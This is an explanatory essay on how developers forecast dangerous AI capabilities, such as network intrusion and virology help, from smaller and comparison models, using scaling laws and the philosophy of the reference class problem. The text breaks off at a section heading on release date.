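# Choosing Reference Classes When Predicting Dangerous AI Capabilities from Smaller Models

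## What is predicted from smaller models, and why?

Developers of large AI models usually want to know what a new model will be able to do before they train it, or at least before they release it. They estimate this from smaller models, older models, copies saved partway through training, and competitors' products. A wrong estimate usually costs money. But for a few abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone build a biological weapon, developers have set danger thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards. Underestimating these abilities can lead developers to deploy a model without the safeguards it needs.

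A *reference class* is the set of existing models that a forecaster treats as similar to a new one. Statisticians and philosophers used the term long before AI developers did, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* uses it in much the same sense. Meta's staff compare a planned model's expected capabilities, computing needs and uses with those of Meta's own models and outside ones. They identify comparable models, test those too, and check the new model against them throughout development. The new model is the *target model*, and the members of its reference class are *comparison models*.

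Developers also test the target model itself, but those results come late. Training a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and a developer that needs tighter security around a model would like to know before training starts. Once the model exists, thorough testing is slow. Large studies with human participants can take months while models change from week to week, so *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes predicting their outcomes from scores on benchmarks that are cheap to run. Outside evaluators often get limited access and little time, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. One policy text, the *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework* hosted by the evaluation group METR, therefore commits a developer to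 forecasting how much training compute its models would need to exceed the thresholds.

### Compute, loss and elicitation

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers, its *parameters*. In pre-training, developers feed it text in small pieces called tokens and adjust the parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. The *loss* is the average of the negative natural logarithm of those probabilities. A model that always gives the true next token a probability of 1 in 20 has a loss of about 3.0, and a better model that always gives it 1 in 10 has a lower loss, about 2.3.

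*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Meta had a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 operations for its largest Llama 3 model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the best use of that budget as 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. Six times the product of those two figures is 4.0 × 10^25, which is close to the budget. During a run of this size, developers save copies of the unfinished model, called *checkpoints*, which they can test like any other model.

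Post-training comes next, when developers train the model further on chosen examples or reward it for good answers. They may also add *scaffolding*, software that lets the model use tools and work through long tasks. *Elicitation* is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing time that testers use to bring out what a model can do, and it can change results a great deal. For example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) limits the number of tokens a model may use in some of its hacking tests. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that without the limit, success rates would rise so far that AISI could no longer reliably calculate a *time horizon*. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

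The standard forecasting curves are based on pre-training compute, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. This complicates forecasting. Some post-training only makes a model more likely to do what it could already do, while some adds behaviour that was out of reach, a distinction central to *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026). When post-training adds behaviour, comparison models that never went through it are poor evidence about the target model.

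### Scores, thresholds and harm

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do things that would help someone, or the model itself, cause severe harm. For hacking, evaluators use cyber ranges, which NIST, the US standards agency, describes as expert-built simulated networks whose vulnerabilities form an attack chain. A range called "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps to break through. Evaluators give a model several attempts and record how many steps it reaches and how often it finishes. In NIST's test, the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the range once in ten attempts, while the strongest US models averaged 28.5 steps.

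For biology, testers often use the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about work with viruses. They report the model's share of correct answers beside human experts' share. Meta gave the test to a coding model, Code World Model. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), the model scored about as well as the experts and worse than the best openly available models.

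Results like these are scores, which are the easiest thing to predict. Predicting whether a model will cross a threshold is harder, since companies define their thresholds by what the model would enable. Meta rates a model as high-risk if its release could "substantially contribute" to a defined threat scenario, such as the automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find. Deciding whether a model meets that standard takes human judgment as well as scores. In June 2026 Anthropic concluded that its Mythos 5 model had reached the company's threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and had stayed below the threshold for novel ones, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

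Real-world harm is even further removed from what evaluations measure. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives an example. Non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Yet a laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant effect of AI on completing the actual multi-stage work. Similarly, AISI notes that hacking ranges currently lack the active defenders and the penalties for setting off alerts that an attacker would meet in a well-defended network. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, explains that capability thresholds are easier to measure than risk thresholds but are a less direct measure of risk. Comparison models can inform a forecast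 of a score and, with some judgment, of a threshold crossing. They provide almost no information about attackers, materials or defences, so a forecast of harm needs other evidence.

### Two steps from compute to task success

The usual forecast of a score has two steps. The first predicts the target's loss from its training compute with a power law:

L(C) = E + A · C^(−a)

The forecaster models loss as L(C) = E + A · C^(−a), where C is compute and E is a floor that no amount of compute gets below. The forecaster fits the constants A and a to small models. Subtracting E and taking logarithms gives ln(L − E) = ln A − a · ln C, which is a straight line in ln C. The forecaster then extends this line to the target model's compute.

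Loss falls slowly along this line. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, measured an exponent a of 0.111 for a standard design. At that value, ten times the compute removes about 23 percent of the loss above the floor, and halving that loss takes roughly 500 times the compute. They also found that some design changes alter the exponent, which earlier researchers had mostly thought fixed. A model whose depth grows during training had an exponent of 0.117, so its advantage over the standard design widens with scale. That advantage was equal to 1.8 times the compute at the largest size they tested, and should reach 2.7 times at 10^25 operations if the trend holds. A curve fitted to one design will therefore mispredict the other, and the error will grow as the curve is extrapolated further.

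The second step goes from loss to task success, and the relation is S-shaped. With b for the success rate from pure guessing, one common form is

S(L) = b + (1 − b) / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

where L₀ is the loss at the middle of the curve and k sets its steepness. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, explain the shape by its two ends. A weak model has a high loss and answers at random, and a strong one approaches 100 percent and can rise no further.

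This step normally uses the loss on the test's correct answers. Loss on general text is a weaker guide, at least across model families. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by their loss on general text and compared the ranking with the models' results on six hard benchmarks. The average rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

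Bhagia and colleagues trained 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, to predict the accuracy of two larger models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Training the small models used less than 1 percent of the compute used to train the larger ones. On four sets of multiple-choice questions, the predictions were within 2 percentage points of the actual accuracy for both larger models. The average error across all eight sets was about 4 points. Chen and colleagues used a similar procedure to predict the score of a held-out model trained with eight times the compute of the largest model in their fit. They predicted a score of 0.384 on a suite of 22 tasks, and the model scored 0.387.

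There is some disagreement about whether to predict loss first and then accuracy from loss, or to predict accuracy directly. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) argue that the errors of the two steps compound, and they got better extrapolations by fitting accuracy directly to compute. When Bhagia and colleagues tried a single step, from model size and data to accuracy, their average error rose above 30 points. The two groups used different formulas, and Krajewski's group fitted its simplest one at a fixed ratio of data to parameters, so the choice of formula may explain the conflict better than the number of steps does. Both groups used tests on which small models already score somewhat above chance. As Patel and colleagues point out, small models and early checkpoints can all look the same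 on the hardest reasoning tasks, and then there is no trend to fit.

Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-curve in the logarithm of compute, according to the studies that *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) brings together. S-curves are hard to extend by eye, so forecasters often convert success rates to *logits*. The logit of a success rate p is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so 50 percent has a logit of 0, 90 percent has 2.2 and 10 percent has −2.2. On this scale, an S-curve running from 0 to 100 percent becomes a straight line. Equal steps of 2.2 along that line raise the success rate from about 1 percent to 10, then to 50, then to 90, so steady progress in logits looks negligible at first and dramatic in the middle.

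Multiple-choice scores need a correction for guessing before they are converted to logits. With four options, a raw score of 40 percent becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75, or 20 percent. A score of exactly zero has no logit, which is a problem when a dangerous ability has not yet appeared.

### Where the comparison models come from

Predictions traditionally come from smaller models in the target model's own family. Models in a *model family* share most of their data and methods, so they differ almost only in size. A developer can also train small models specifically to make predictions, as Bhagia and colleagues did. These models are cheap to train, but they may be too weak to get a measurable score on the test that matters.

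Checkpoints from the target model's own training run share its size, design and data, but have had less training. Patel and colleagues used early checkpoints to forecast accuracy at up to 18 times the checkpoints' training compute.

A developer's previous generation of models is finished, capable and fully tested, but was built with older data and methods. Meta used both older models and small models from the new generation to forecast Llama 3's performance. It first predicted loss from compute using only the small new models, which were trained with at most 10^22 operations. To predict accuracy from loss, it added the older Llama 2 models, which were strong enough to fill in the upper part of the curve. The forecast extended to about 3,800 times the compute of the largest small model, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that it only slightly underestimated the final result on a science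 benchmark.

Other developers' models widen the range further. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) used them because most of its own small models scored no better than chance. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, used only outside models. It checked six forecasting methods against 38 models from a public leaderboard, then used release date to predict a general ability rating, and that rating to predict scores on three benchmarks, one of them for hacking. Such a forecast needs no access to anyone's training data, but the models in it differ in nearly everything a developer can vary.

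These sources can point to different answers for the same target. In spring 2026 AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Anthropic's Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones". An earlier checkpoint had finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts, by the account in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had managed 2 of 10 and was only the second model ever to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, which means that none of Anthropic's previous models had done it. The simplest possible forecast copies a comparison model's result unchanged:

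| Comparison | Full completions | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | −0.85 |
| Another developer's model, GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | −1.39 |
| Anthropic's previous models | none | undefined |
| Newer checkpoint, as observed | 6 of 10 | 0.41 |

The newer checkpoint beat all of them, but ten attempts is a small sample. If the attempts are independent, 3 successes in 10 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, and 6 in 10 with a rate from 26 to 88 percent, so chance could account for much of the gap between the two checkpoints. Chance explains less well the result on AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial control system. No model had finished it before, so every available comparison gave a forecast of zero, yet the newer checkpoint finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that its estimates can change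 as much with a later iteration of the same model as with a new release. Before the test, a forecaster could have defended any row of the table as the right comparison, a difficulty that philosophers call the reference class problem.

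## Why is there no single correct reference class for a new model?

The logician John Venn described this problem in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866, using the example of John Smith, a 50-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis. An insurer estimating how long Smith will live would get different answers from the death rates of Englishmen, 50-year-olds and people with tuberculosis. Smith belongs to all of these groups and to indefinitely many others, because every property he has places him in another class. Venn also imagined that living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. Both figures could be true, and a doctor who knew them would still not know whether to send Smith there.

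The twentieth-century philosopher Hans Reichenbach held that a probability is a frequency, the share of cases in a long series that turn out a certain way. A single event has no frequency of its own, so a forecaster has to put it into a class first, and the probability changes with the class. Reichenbach named this the problem of the reference class. Forecasts about a new AI model face the same problem. The model belongs to a model family, to the models trained with about as much compute, to the year's releases and to one developer's products, and these groups can have very different success rates on the same hacking test.

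### Other theories of probability have the same problem

Many philosophers have treated the reference class problem as a fatal objection to defining probabilities as frequencies. In 2007, Alan Hájek argued that the main rival definitions face the same problem.

The classical definition of probability, which goes back to Laplace, divides the number of favourable cases by the number of equally possible cases, so the answer depends on how someone lists the cases. In a standard example, all we know is that a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. The chance that a cube's side is under half a metre is 1/2 if all side lengths are equally possible, but 1/8 if all volumes are, because such a cube has a volume under one eighth of a cubic metre. On the logical definition, which Keynes and Carnap developed, a probability is the degree to which evidence supports a conclusion. It depends on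 the evidence a person takes into account and, in Carnap's system, also on the language that describes the evidence.

Other philosophers define a probability as a propensity, the tendency of a repeatable set-up to produce a certain result. A forecaster then has to decide what counts as repeating the set-up. A developer could repeat a training run with the same data and a different random seed, or with the same budget and new data. These two kinds of repetition might produce models that pass a test at different rates.

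Subjectivists define probabilities as degrees of belief. If those beliefs only have to be consistent with one another, a forecaster may believe almost anything about a new model. If they also have to match observed frequencies, the forecaster must choose which frequencies to match. Devanesan (2023) makes a similar point in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replying to a proposal that doctors treat a patient's probabilities as degrees of belief. Doctors would still have to decide which objective considerations should shape those beliefs.

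Hájek accepted that some versions of these theories avoid the problem. For example, a subjectivist who demands only consistency never has to pick a class. But he called such accounts "no-theory" theories, because they leave it unclear why anyone should use probabilities to guide decisions.

Hájek also separated a metaphysical problem, about what the probability of a single event is, from an epistemological one, about which probability a person should rely on. Textbooks usually treat unconditional probabilities as basic and define the probability of A given B as P(A and B)/P(B). Hájek instead treated conditional probability as basic, so a probability is always relative to some condition, just as a speed is always relative to something. A car can travel at 100 km/h relative to the road and at 10 km/h relative to the car beside it. Likewise, the probability that a target model passes a test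 can be 5 percent given its family and 40 percent given its compute. These are different quantities, so they don't contradict each other, and there is no further "real" probability for a forecaster to discover.

That solves only the metaphysical problem. Hájek conceded that the epistemological problem remains, and a developer deciding whether to pay for tighter security before training cannot act on both a 5 percent and a 40 percent probability. Conditioning on everything known about the target model does not help, because the only member of the resulting class is the target itself, which has no results yet.

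### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. An insurer with good records on 50-year-old Englishmen with tuberculosis should use those and ignore the figures for Englishmen in general. The rule is a sensible compromise, since members of a narrow class resemble the case more closely but a wide class has more data. Hájek raised several objections to the rule, all of which apply to AI models.

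Reichenbach's rule does not specify how many cases make statistics "reliable." Estimating a proportion near one half to within 10 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 100 independent cases, and getting within 5 points takes about 400. A model family with five finished sizes meets neither standard. Testers can give each model more attempts at a test, but this only measures those five models more precisely and does not increase the number of models in the class.

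Two classes may also be equally narrow. Suppose a developer plans a model much larger than any it has built. All the finished models in its family are smaller, and all the finished models with similar compute come from other developers. The planned model belongs to both the "same family" and "same compute" classes, but no finished model does. If each class has five finished models, the rule gives no reason to prefer either. If the family has only three, it counts as narrower, but only because the developer happened to train fewer sizes, which doesn't make those three models better evidence.

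A stricter definition avoids this problem by calling one class narrower than another only if it lies entirely inside it, as the Llama 3 models lie inside the class of Meta's models. But this definition often gives no ranking. The "same family" and "same compute" classes overlap, but neither contains the other, so neither is narrower. Counting the properties that the target shares with each class doesn't reliably rank them either, because the count depends on how the properties are described. "Same family" is one property, or three if training data, design and developer are listed separately.

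Reichenbach knew that reference classes could conflict in this way and advised collecting more cases from the overlap. An insurer can do that by waiting, but a developer would have to train a large model from its own family, which is the very model whose capabilities it is trying to predict.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) uses a well-known puzzle about gatecrashers to show how reference classes can give conflicting answers. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid for admission. The crowd includes ten former boy scouts, nine of whom paid, and three Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former scout there. The chance that he didn't pay is 99 percent based on the whole crowd, 33 percent based on the Canadians and 10 percent based on the scouts.

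Taken literally, these numbers imply that Alfred paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so someone who paid must be both a scout and a Canadian, and only Alfred is both. If the total were eleven, the percentages would barely change, and the puzzle would work as intended because the totals would no longer reveal whether Alfred paid. Totals for overlapping classes can therefore sometimes settle a case that nobody has observed directly. They can't do this for an untrained AI model, because its result is not yet included in any totals.

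The mathematician James Franklin amended Reichenbach's rule so that a forecaster should narrow a class only by relevant features, meaning those that correlate with the outcome. *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem* (Franklin, 2010) discusses an American court case in which a judge had to estimate how much heroin Charles Shonubi had carried through a New York airport on seven earlier trips. The estimate used data on other Nigerian smugglers caught at the airport in the same period. Shonubi was also a toll collector, but nobody had reason to think this affected the amount. On Franklin's account, the ideal class contains the cases that share every relevant feature with the one in question.

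If family and compute are both relevant, the ideal reference class would contain models that match the developer's planned model on both, but there are none. Franklin calls the problem of combining the remaining classes "unsolved". The choice among them hardly matters if their estimates are close, but any combination of conflicting estimates is unreliable. Even then, a forecaster may do better by weighting several classes than by relying on one.

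### When can a forecaster stop narrowing?

Another philosopher of science, Wesley Salmon, proposed that a reference class is good enough when it is *homogeneous*, meaning that no further admissible property divides it into parts with different frequencies of the outcome. Class A is homogeneous for outcome B if P(B | A and C) = P(B | A) for every admissible property C. A property is admissible only if it doesn't depend on the outcome, because "models that passed the test" would otherwise split every class. Within a homogeneous class, a forecaster can ignore the remaining details without making the forecast worse.

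Roth and Tolbert recount an incident that shows what can go wrong when a reference class is not homogeneous. At a Washington club where most of the attendants and few of the members were black, a white woman handed a black member her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. A real statistical pattern supported her assumption, but all the attendants wore uniforms and the man did not, so a visible feature split the class and reversed the inference.

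Nobody can confirm that a class is homogeneous. Roth and Tolbert point out that the requirement covers every possible way of dividing the class, which is more than finite data and computation can check. A class of 20 models can be split into two groups in 524,287 ways, and some of those splits will separate the models that passed from those that failed by chance.

Small classes can also hide real differences. Suppose that 10 of 20 comparison models had a certain kind of post-training, and that seven of those ten pass a test, compared with three of the other ten. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 18 percent of the time, so the forecaster can neither dismiss the effect of the post-training nor rely on it. If the target model has a feature that no comparison model has, the forecaster can't estimate that feature's effect from these data.

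### Choosing a class as statisticians choose a model

Lawyers have to choose a reference class even when philosophers can't say which one is correct. *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (Cheng, 2009) describes a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and tries to show that the spill doubled her risk. To make her background risk look small, she compares herself with women under 50 who have no family history of cancer. The defendant points out that she smokes. Lawyers propose plausible classes that conflict, and intuition is little help in choosing between them, though jurors would reject a silly class such as women who own blue handbags and like sushi.

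Cheng proposes treating the choice as *model selection*, the statistical problem of deciding how complicated a formula to fit to data. An overly narrow class fits the noise, like a wiggly curve that passes through every point, while an overly broad class misses the pattern, like a straight line through points that clearly bend. A court could compare the two sides' classes using statistical scores that balance fit against complexity.

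One such score is the Akaike information criterion:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln Λ

Here k is the number of quantities the statistician fits to the data, and Λ is the probability of the data under the fitted formula. A lower score is better. For example, in the gatecrasher puzzle, corrected to eleven payers, treating the crowd as one class means fitting one payment rate, and dividing it in two means fitting two.

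| How the crowd is divided | Chance that Alfred failed to pay | AIC |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 99% | 123 |
| Canadians and others | 33% | 110 |
| Former scouts and others | 10% | 39 |

A court using this method would choose the scouts as the reference class by a wide margin. But nearly all of the score comes from the 999 people other than the Canadian scout. Dividing the crowd by scouting scores well because nine of the eleven payers are scouts, which is no evidence about whether a Canadian scout behaves more like other scouts or other Canadians. An AI forecaster could make the same mistake, because grouping models by compute might fit past models' scores best and still mislead about a target whose training data differ from those of every other model its size.

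Cheng admits that nobody knows how to find the single best model, so his method can only show which of two proposed classes is better. That is enough in court, where each side has good reason to propose a strong alternative. But a developer preparing an internal forecast may have no opponent to propose a class that gives a worse result.

The score is also open to dispute. Franklin calls Akaike's criterion respectable but doubts its theoretical basis, since other statisticians get equally good predictions from smooth curves with many fitted quantities. They judge a curve by cross-validation, which means leaving out a data point and checking how well the curve predicts it. *The Material Theory of Induction* goes further and argues that simplicity has no general power to identify the truth, and that a preference for simple hypotheses works only when it reflects background facts about the case.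 If so, a forecaster who groups models by family relies on a belief about how training works, and should defend that belief directly.

When the number of cases n is small, statisticians often add a correction of 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1) to the criterion, where k is the number of fitted quantities. With five models and three fitted quantities, the correction is 24, which equals the ordinary penalty for twelve extra quantities. The score then reflects the shortage of data more than any difference between the classes.

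### One prediction or many

Roth and Tolbert accept that statistics cannot settle a single case like Alfred's, which they call the individual reference class problem. They argue that the outlook is much better for the reference class problem at scale, where someone makes many predictions with the same rule. For example, a hospital might use a formula to give every patient a probability of being readmitted within 12 weeks.

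A forecasting rule is consistent with a class if its average prediction for the class is within a small tolerance of the observed frequency. A method called multicalibration can make one rule consistent with a long list of classes at once. This aim is more modest than Salmon's because it covers only the classes on the list. Two rules could be consistent with every listed class and still give many patients very different probabilities.

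With enough data, the disagreement alone shows that at least one of the rules is wrong. Suppose the two rules differ by more than ε on at least a fraction ε of all cases. One of the rules must give the higher probability in at least half of those cases, which make up at least a fraction ε/2 of all cases. Within that group, the rules' average predictions differ by more than ε, so the observed frequency must be more than ε/2 away from at least one of them. For example, if one rule predicts that 60 percent of a group will be readmitted and the other predicts 30 percent, at least one is off by 15 points or more. If 35 percent are readmitted, the rule that predicted 60 percent is wrong by 25 points.

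The hospital can then correct the failed rule by moving its predictions for that group towards the observed rate. Each correction lowers the rule's Brier score, the average squared difference between predictions and outcomes, by an amount proportional to ε³. The score cannot fall below zero, so the process must end after a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε³. By then the two rules nearly agree on nearly all cases, and both are at least as accurate as before.

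Getting the rules to agree takes a lot of data. In Roth and Tolbert's example, the rules start with Brier scores of at most 0.1. For them to agree within 5 points on 95 percent of cases, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 800 rounds and 34,000 independent cases, ignoring constant factors. This requirement does not depend on how many details describe each case.

There are far fewer leading AI models than that. Putting Apollo Research's 38 leaderboard models into the same formula gives an ε of about 0.35. This guarantees only that the two rules agree within 35 percentage points on 65 percent of models, which is of little use to a developer.

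There are far more test tasks than models. If each pairing of a model with a task counts as a case, 38 models and 900 tasks make 34,200 cases. A developer could forecast the target model's result on every task twice, once from its model family and once from models with similar compute, and look for the tasks on which the forecasts disagree. After testing the target, the developer can see which forecast failed on those tasks and correct the rule for choosing a reference class before using it on the next model.

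But tasks given to the same model are not independent cases. A model that turns out stronger than expected will beat its forecast on many tasks at once. The standard adjustment for this clustering in survey statistics counts m correlated results as only m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between any two. If the forecast errors on any two tasks have a correlation of just 0.1, then 900 tasks on one model count as about 10 independent cases, and adding tasks can never raise that number above 10. The 38 models would then supply about 380 cases, enough for agreement within 18 points on 82 percent of them.

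Roth and Tolbert's guarantee also holds only if old and new cases come from the same distribution, and developers build a larger model because they expect it to differ from the old ones. Their procedure could help a developer improve its forecasts of ordinary task scores across many models, but predicting whether one model will cross one danger threshold is still an individual problem, like Alfred's.

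### The dispute over the outside view

Forecasters of AI have argued about reference classes for decades, usually under the name of the *outside view*. Taking the outside view means predicting a case from the record of similar cases and setting its own details aside. Research on planning strongly supports this approach. In one study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline but finished one day before. When the researchers asked when they had finished similar work in the past, the students said one day before the deadline.

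Deciding what counts as similar work is harder when the event has never happened. On a mailing list in 2005, the economist Robin Hanson suggested grouping predictions about advanced AI with past predictions of events that forecasters believed were unprecedented. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected that anyone choosing that class already knew roughly what the data would show. If forecasters have an answer in mind when they choose a class, that answer will influence what they consider relevant. Hanson (2005) replied in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* that detailed reasoning about a single case is so often bad that even a crude comparison usually improves on it.

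Yudkowsky later called this kind of argument "reference class tennis". *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010) describes three classes for the idea that self-improving AI will transform the world. One blogger compared it with earlier beliefs in the coming of a new world and said that none of them had come true. Hanson compared it with the rise of farming and industry. The human population had doubled every 230,000 years among hunters and every 860 years among farmers, and the industrial economy came to double about every 15 years, so Hanson projected a next phase with a doubling time of one to two weeks. Yudkowsky himself chose the origin of life and the origin of human design, which suggested that anyone expecting gradual change would look foolish. Each of them had a class that supported what he already believed, and whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards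 that the class matching the outcome was obviously the right one.

Yudkowsky accepted that reference classes work when the past cases are as similar to the new case as they are to one another, like balls drawn from the same barrel. In a comment under the post, Hanson denied trying to close off debate and proposed comparing the categories people use by their reliability and track record. Hanson is probably right that a crude comparison beats unaided intuition, but Yudkowsky's condition is more useful for choosing among comparisons because a forecaster can partly check it. If each model in a family used four times the compute of the one before, the next model in the sequence roughly meets the condition, but a model with a thousand times the compute and a new kind of post-training does not.

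The term "outside view" has also become vague. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, the AI forecaster Kokotajlo (2021) lists the practices that people describe this way, including extending trends, deferring to surveys and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. Kokotajlo guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class at all, and worries that people trust the other methods because reference classes have a good reputation. Kokotajlo proposes dropping the phrase and naming the method instead. One reviewer replied that the phrase is still useful for distinguishing between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms. Kokotajlo's advice is easy to follow in capability forecasts, and colleagues can check a forecast only if it gives a specific basis, such as "the developer's last six models".

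Forecasters can limit reference class tennis by writing down the comparison models, the test and the elicitation method before anyone tests the target model. This record prevents them from swapping the class after a bad forecast, or from misremembering a successful class as the obvious choice.

Registering a reference class does not fully answer Yudkowsky's 2005 objection, however, because the comparison models' scores are usually already known. If a developer's older models fail a hacking test and its rivals' models pass, the developer knows what each class will predict before registering either. A rule that the developer fixes once and applies to several models in a row would be harder to game. For example, the developer could always use its previous generation together with outside models that have between a third and three times the target's compute. Others could then compare the rule's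 errors over time with those of a rival rule.

Registering a reference class in advance does not make it relevant. A forecaster can register a poor class in good faith, and a single result will rarely expose the mistake, since a forecast of 20 percent is compatible with either a pass or a failure. Registration also achieves nothing if a developer registers ten classes and later reports only the most reassuring one. The developer would need to publish all ten forecasts or commit beforehand to a way of combining them.

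## Which features should the comparison models share with the new one?

Franklin advised narrowing a reference class only by relevant features, and AI forecasters can test which features are relevant. They set aside the newest results from models that developers have already tested, then predict those results twice, once from all the older models and once from only the older models that share a feature with the newer ones. The feature is relevant if matching on it reduces the errors. But every extra requirement leaves fewer comparison models, so forecasters prefer to adjust for a difference where they can. A scaling curve, for example, adjusts for compute, which lets them use models with any amount of it.

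Most forecasts adjust for model size and the number of training tokens. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) used 92 open models to measure how much those two features leave out. Adding others, such as the make-up of the training data, improved predictions of benchmark performance by 3 to 28 percent. Matching on more features leaves fewer comparison models, which a 28 percent gain might justify but a 3 percent gain hardly would.

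### Training compute and loss

A forecaster who ignores compute may compare the target with models trained on far less of it, and will then usually underestimate the target. But models trained with the same compute can still differ in loss. Training 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes as much compute as training 1 billion parameters on 10 trillion, but generally produces a different loss. Small models are cheaper to run, so developers often train them on more text than would give the lowest loss for the compute. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) corrects for this by replacing each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have produced the same loss.

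Matching models by loss works well if they were trained on the same data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on an earlier finding that such models have about the same abilities when their losses are equal, even if their sizes and designs differ. Lourie, Cho and colleagues checked this on two designs, and accuracy on several easy tests followed a single trend. When a developer changes the data, equal loss no longer guarantees equal ability, but the error can still be small. Meta's forecast for Llama 3 combined two generations of models trained on different data and came close.

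Small models also need well-tuned hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training. One example is the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model. Lourie and colleagues fitted curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and used them to predict the loss of models with up to 268 million. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each scale, they could not fit a reliable curve. With 64 combinations they could fit a curve, but it predicted the larger models' loss poorly. With 256, the predictions were accurate.

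The smallest models were the most sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of randomly chosen combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. A developer who puts the same small effort into tuning every size will therefore underestimate the smallest models most. The fitted curve can then overstate the effect of scale, because better settings alone would have improved the smallest models' results.

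Small-scale results can carry over to a model about eight times the size of the largest one in the fit. Lourie and colleagues are more doubtful about extrapolating further. When they fitted the curve to separate samples of 128 training runs, the fits agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, because each sample gave a different estimate of the lower limit that loss approaches.

### General ability scores

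Models from different developers rarely share training data, so forecasters need a measure other than loss to compare them. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed using general ability, estimated from ordinary benchmark scores. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks covering knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation between models. One sum, roughly an average of all eight scores, captured nearly 80 percent of the variation, and three sums together captured about 97 percent.

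An *observational scaling law* uses these few ability factors as a link between compute and the task of interest:

S = θ · log C + ν

logit(p) = β · S + α

Here C is a model's training compute, S is its ability factors and p is its success rate on the task. The constants θ and ν differ between families, because some developers get more ability from the same compute. The constants β and α are the same for every family, so once a forecaster knows a model's S, its family should not change the predicted p.

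Model families differed greatly in how much they gained from more compute. Ten times the compute raised the main ability factor by 0.52 in Meta's Llama 2 family but by only 0.13 in OPT, an older Meta family. At those rates, OPT would need 10,000 times the compute to match Llama 2's gain from ten times. A forecaster who put both families on one compute curve would be wrong about both, even though they came from the same developer.

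Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting it to weaker models and predicting the performance of stronger ones. Predicting from the ability factors instead of compute reduced the typical error from about 35 percentage points to 10 on two-digit multiplication, and from 14 to 6 on questions in Persian. They also registered predictions for future models in May 2024. When they checked these against 20 new models four months later, the predictions were good on the same tasks.

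This comparison favours the ability factors in one respect, because the researchers already had the stronger models' scores on the ordinary benchmarks. Before training the target model, a developer has no such scores and must first predict its general ability, for example from small models in the same family. Any error in that prediction carries over to the prediction of task performance.

General scores can also mislead if a model's training data included the benchmark questions. The scores will then overstate the model's ability, and a forecast of its hacking skill based on them will be too high. How much weight each benchmark should get also depends on the task. When Ruan and colleagues predicted how well models would work as agents, which act over many steps, programming scores had a particularly large weight. A forecaster predicting hacking skill would probably do better with a score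 that emphasises programming than with a plain average.

### Release date

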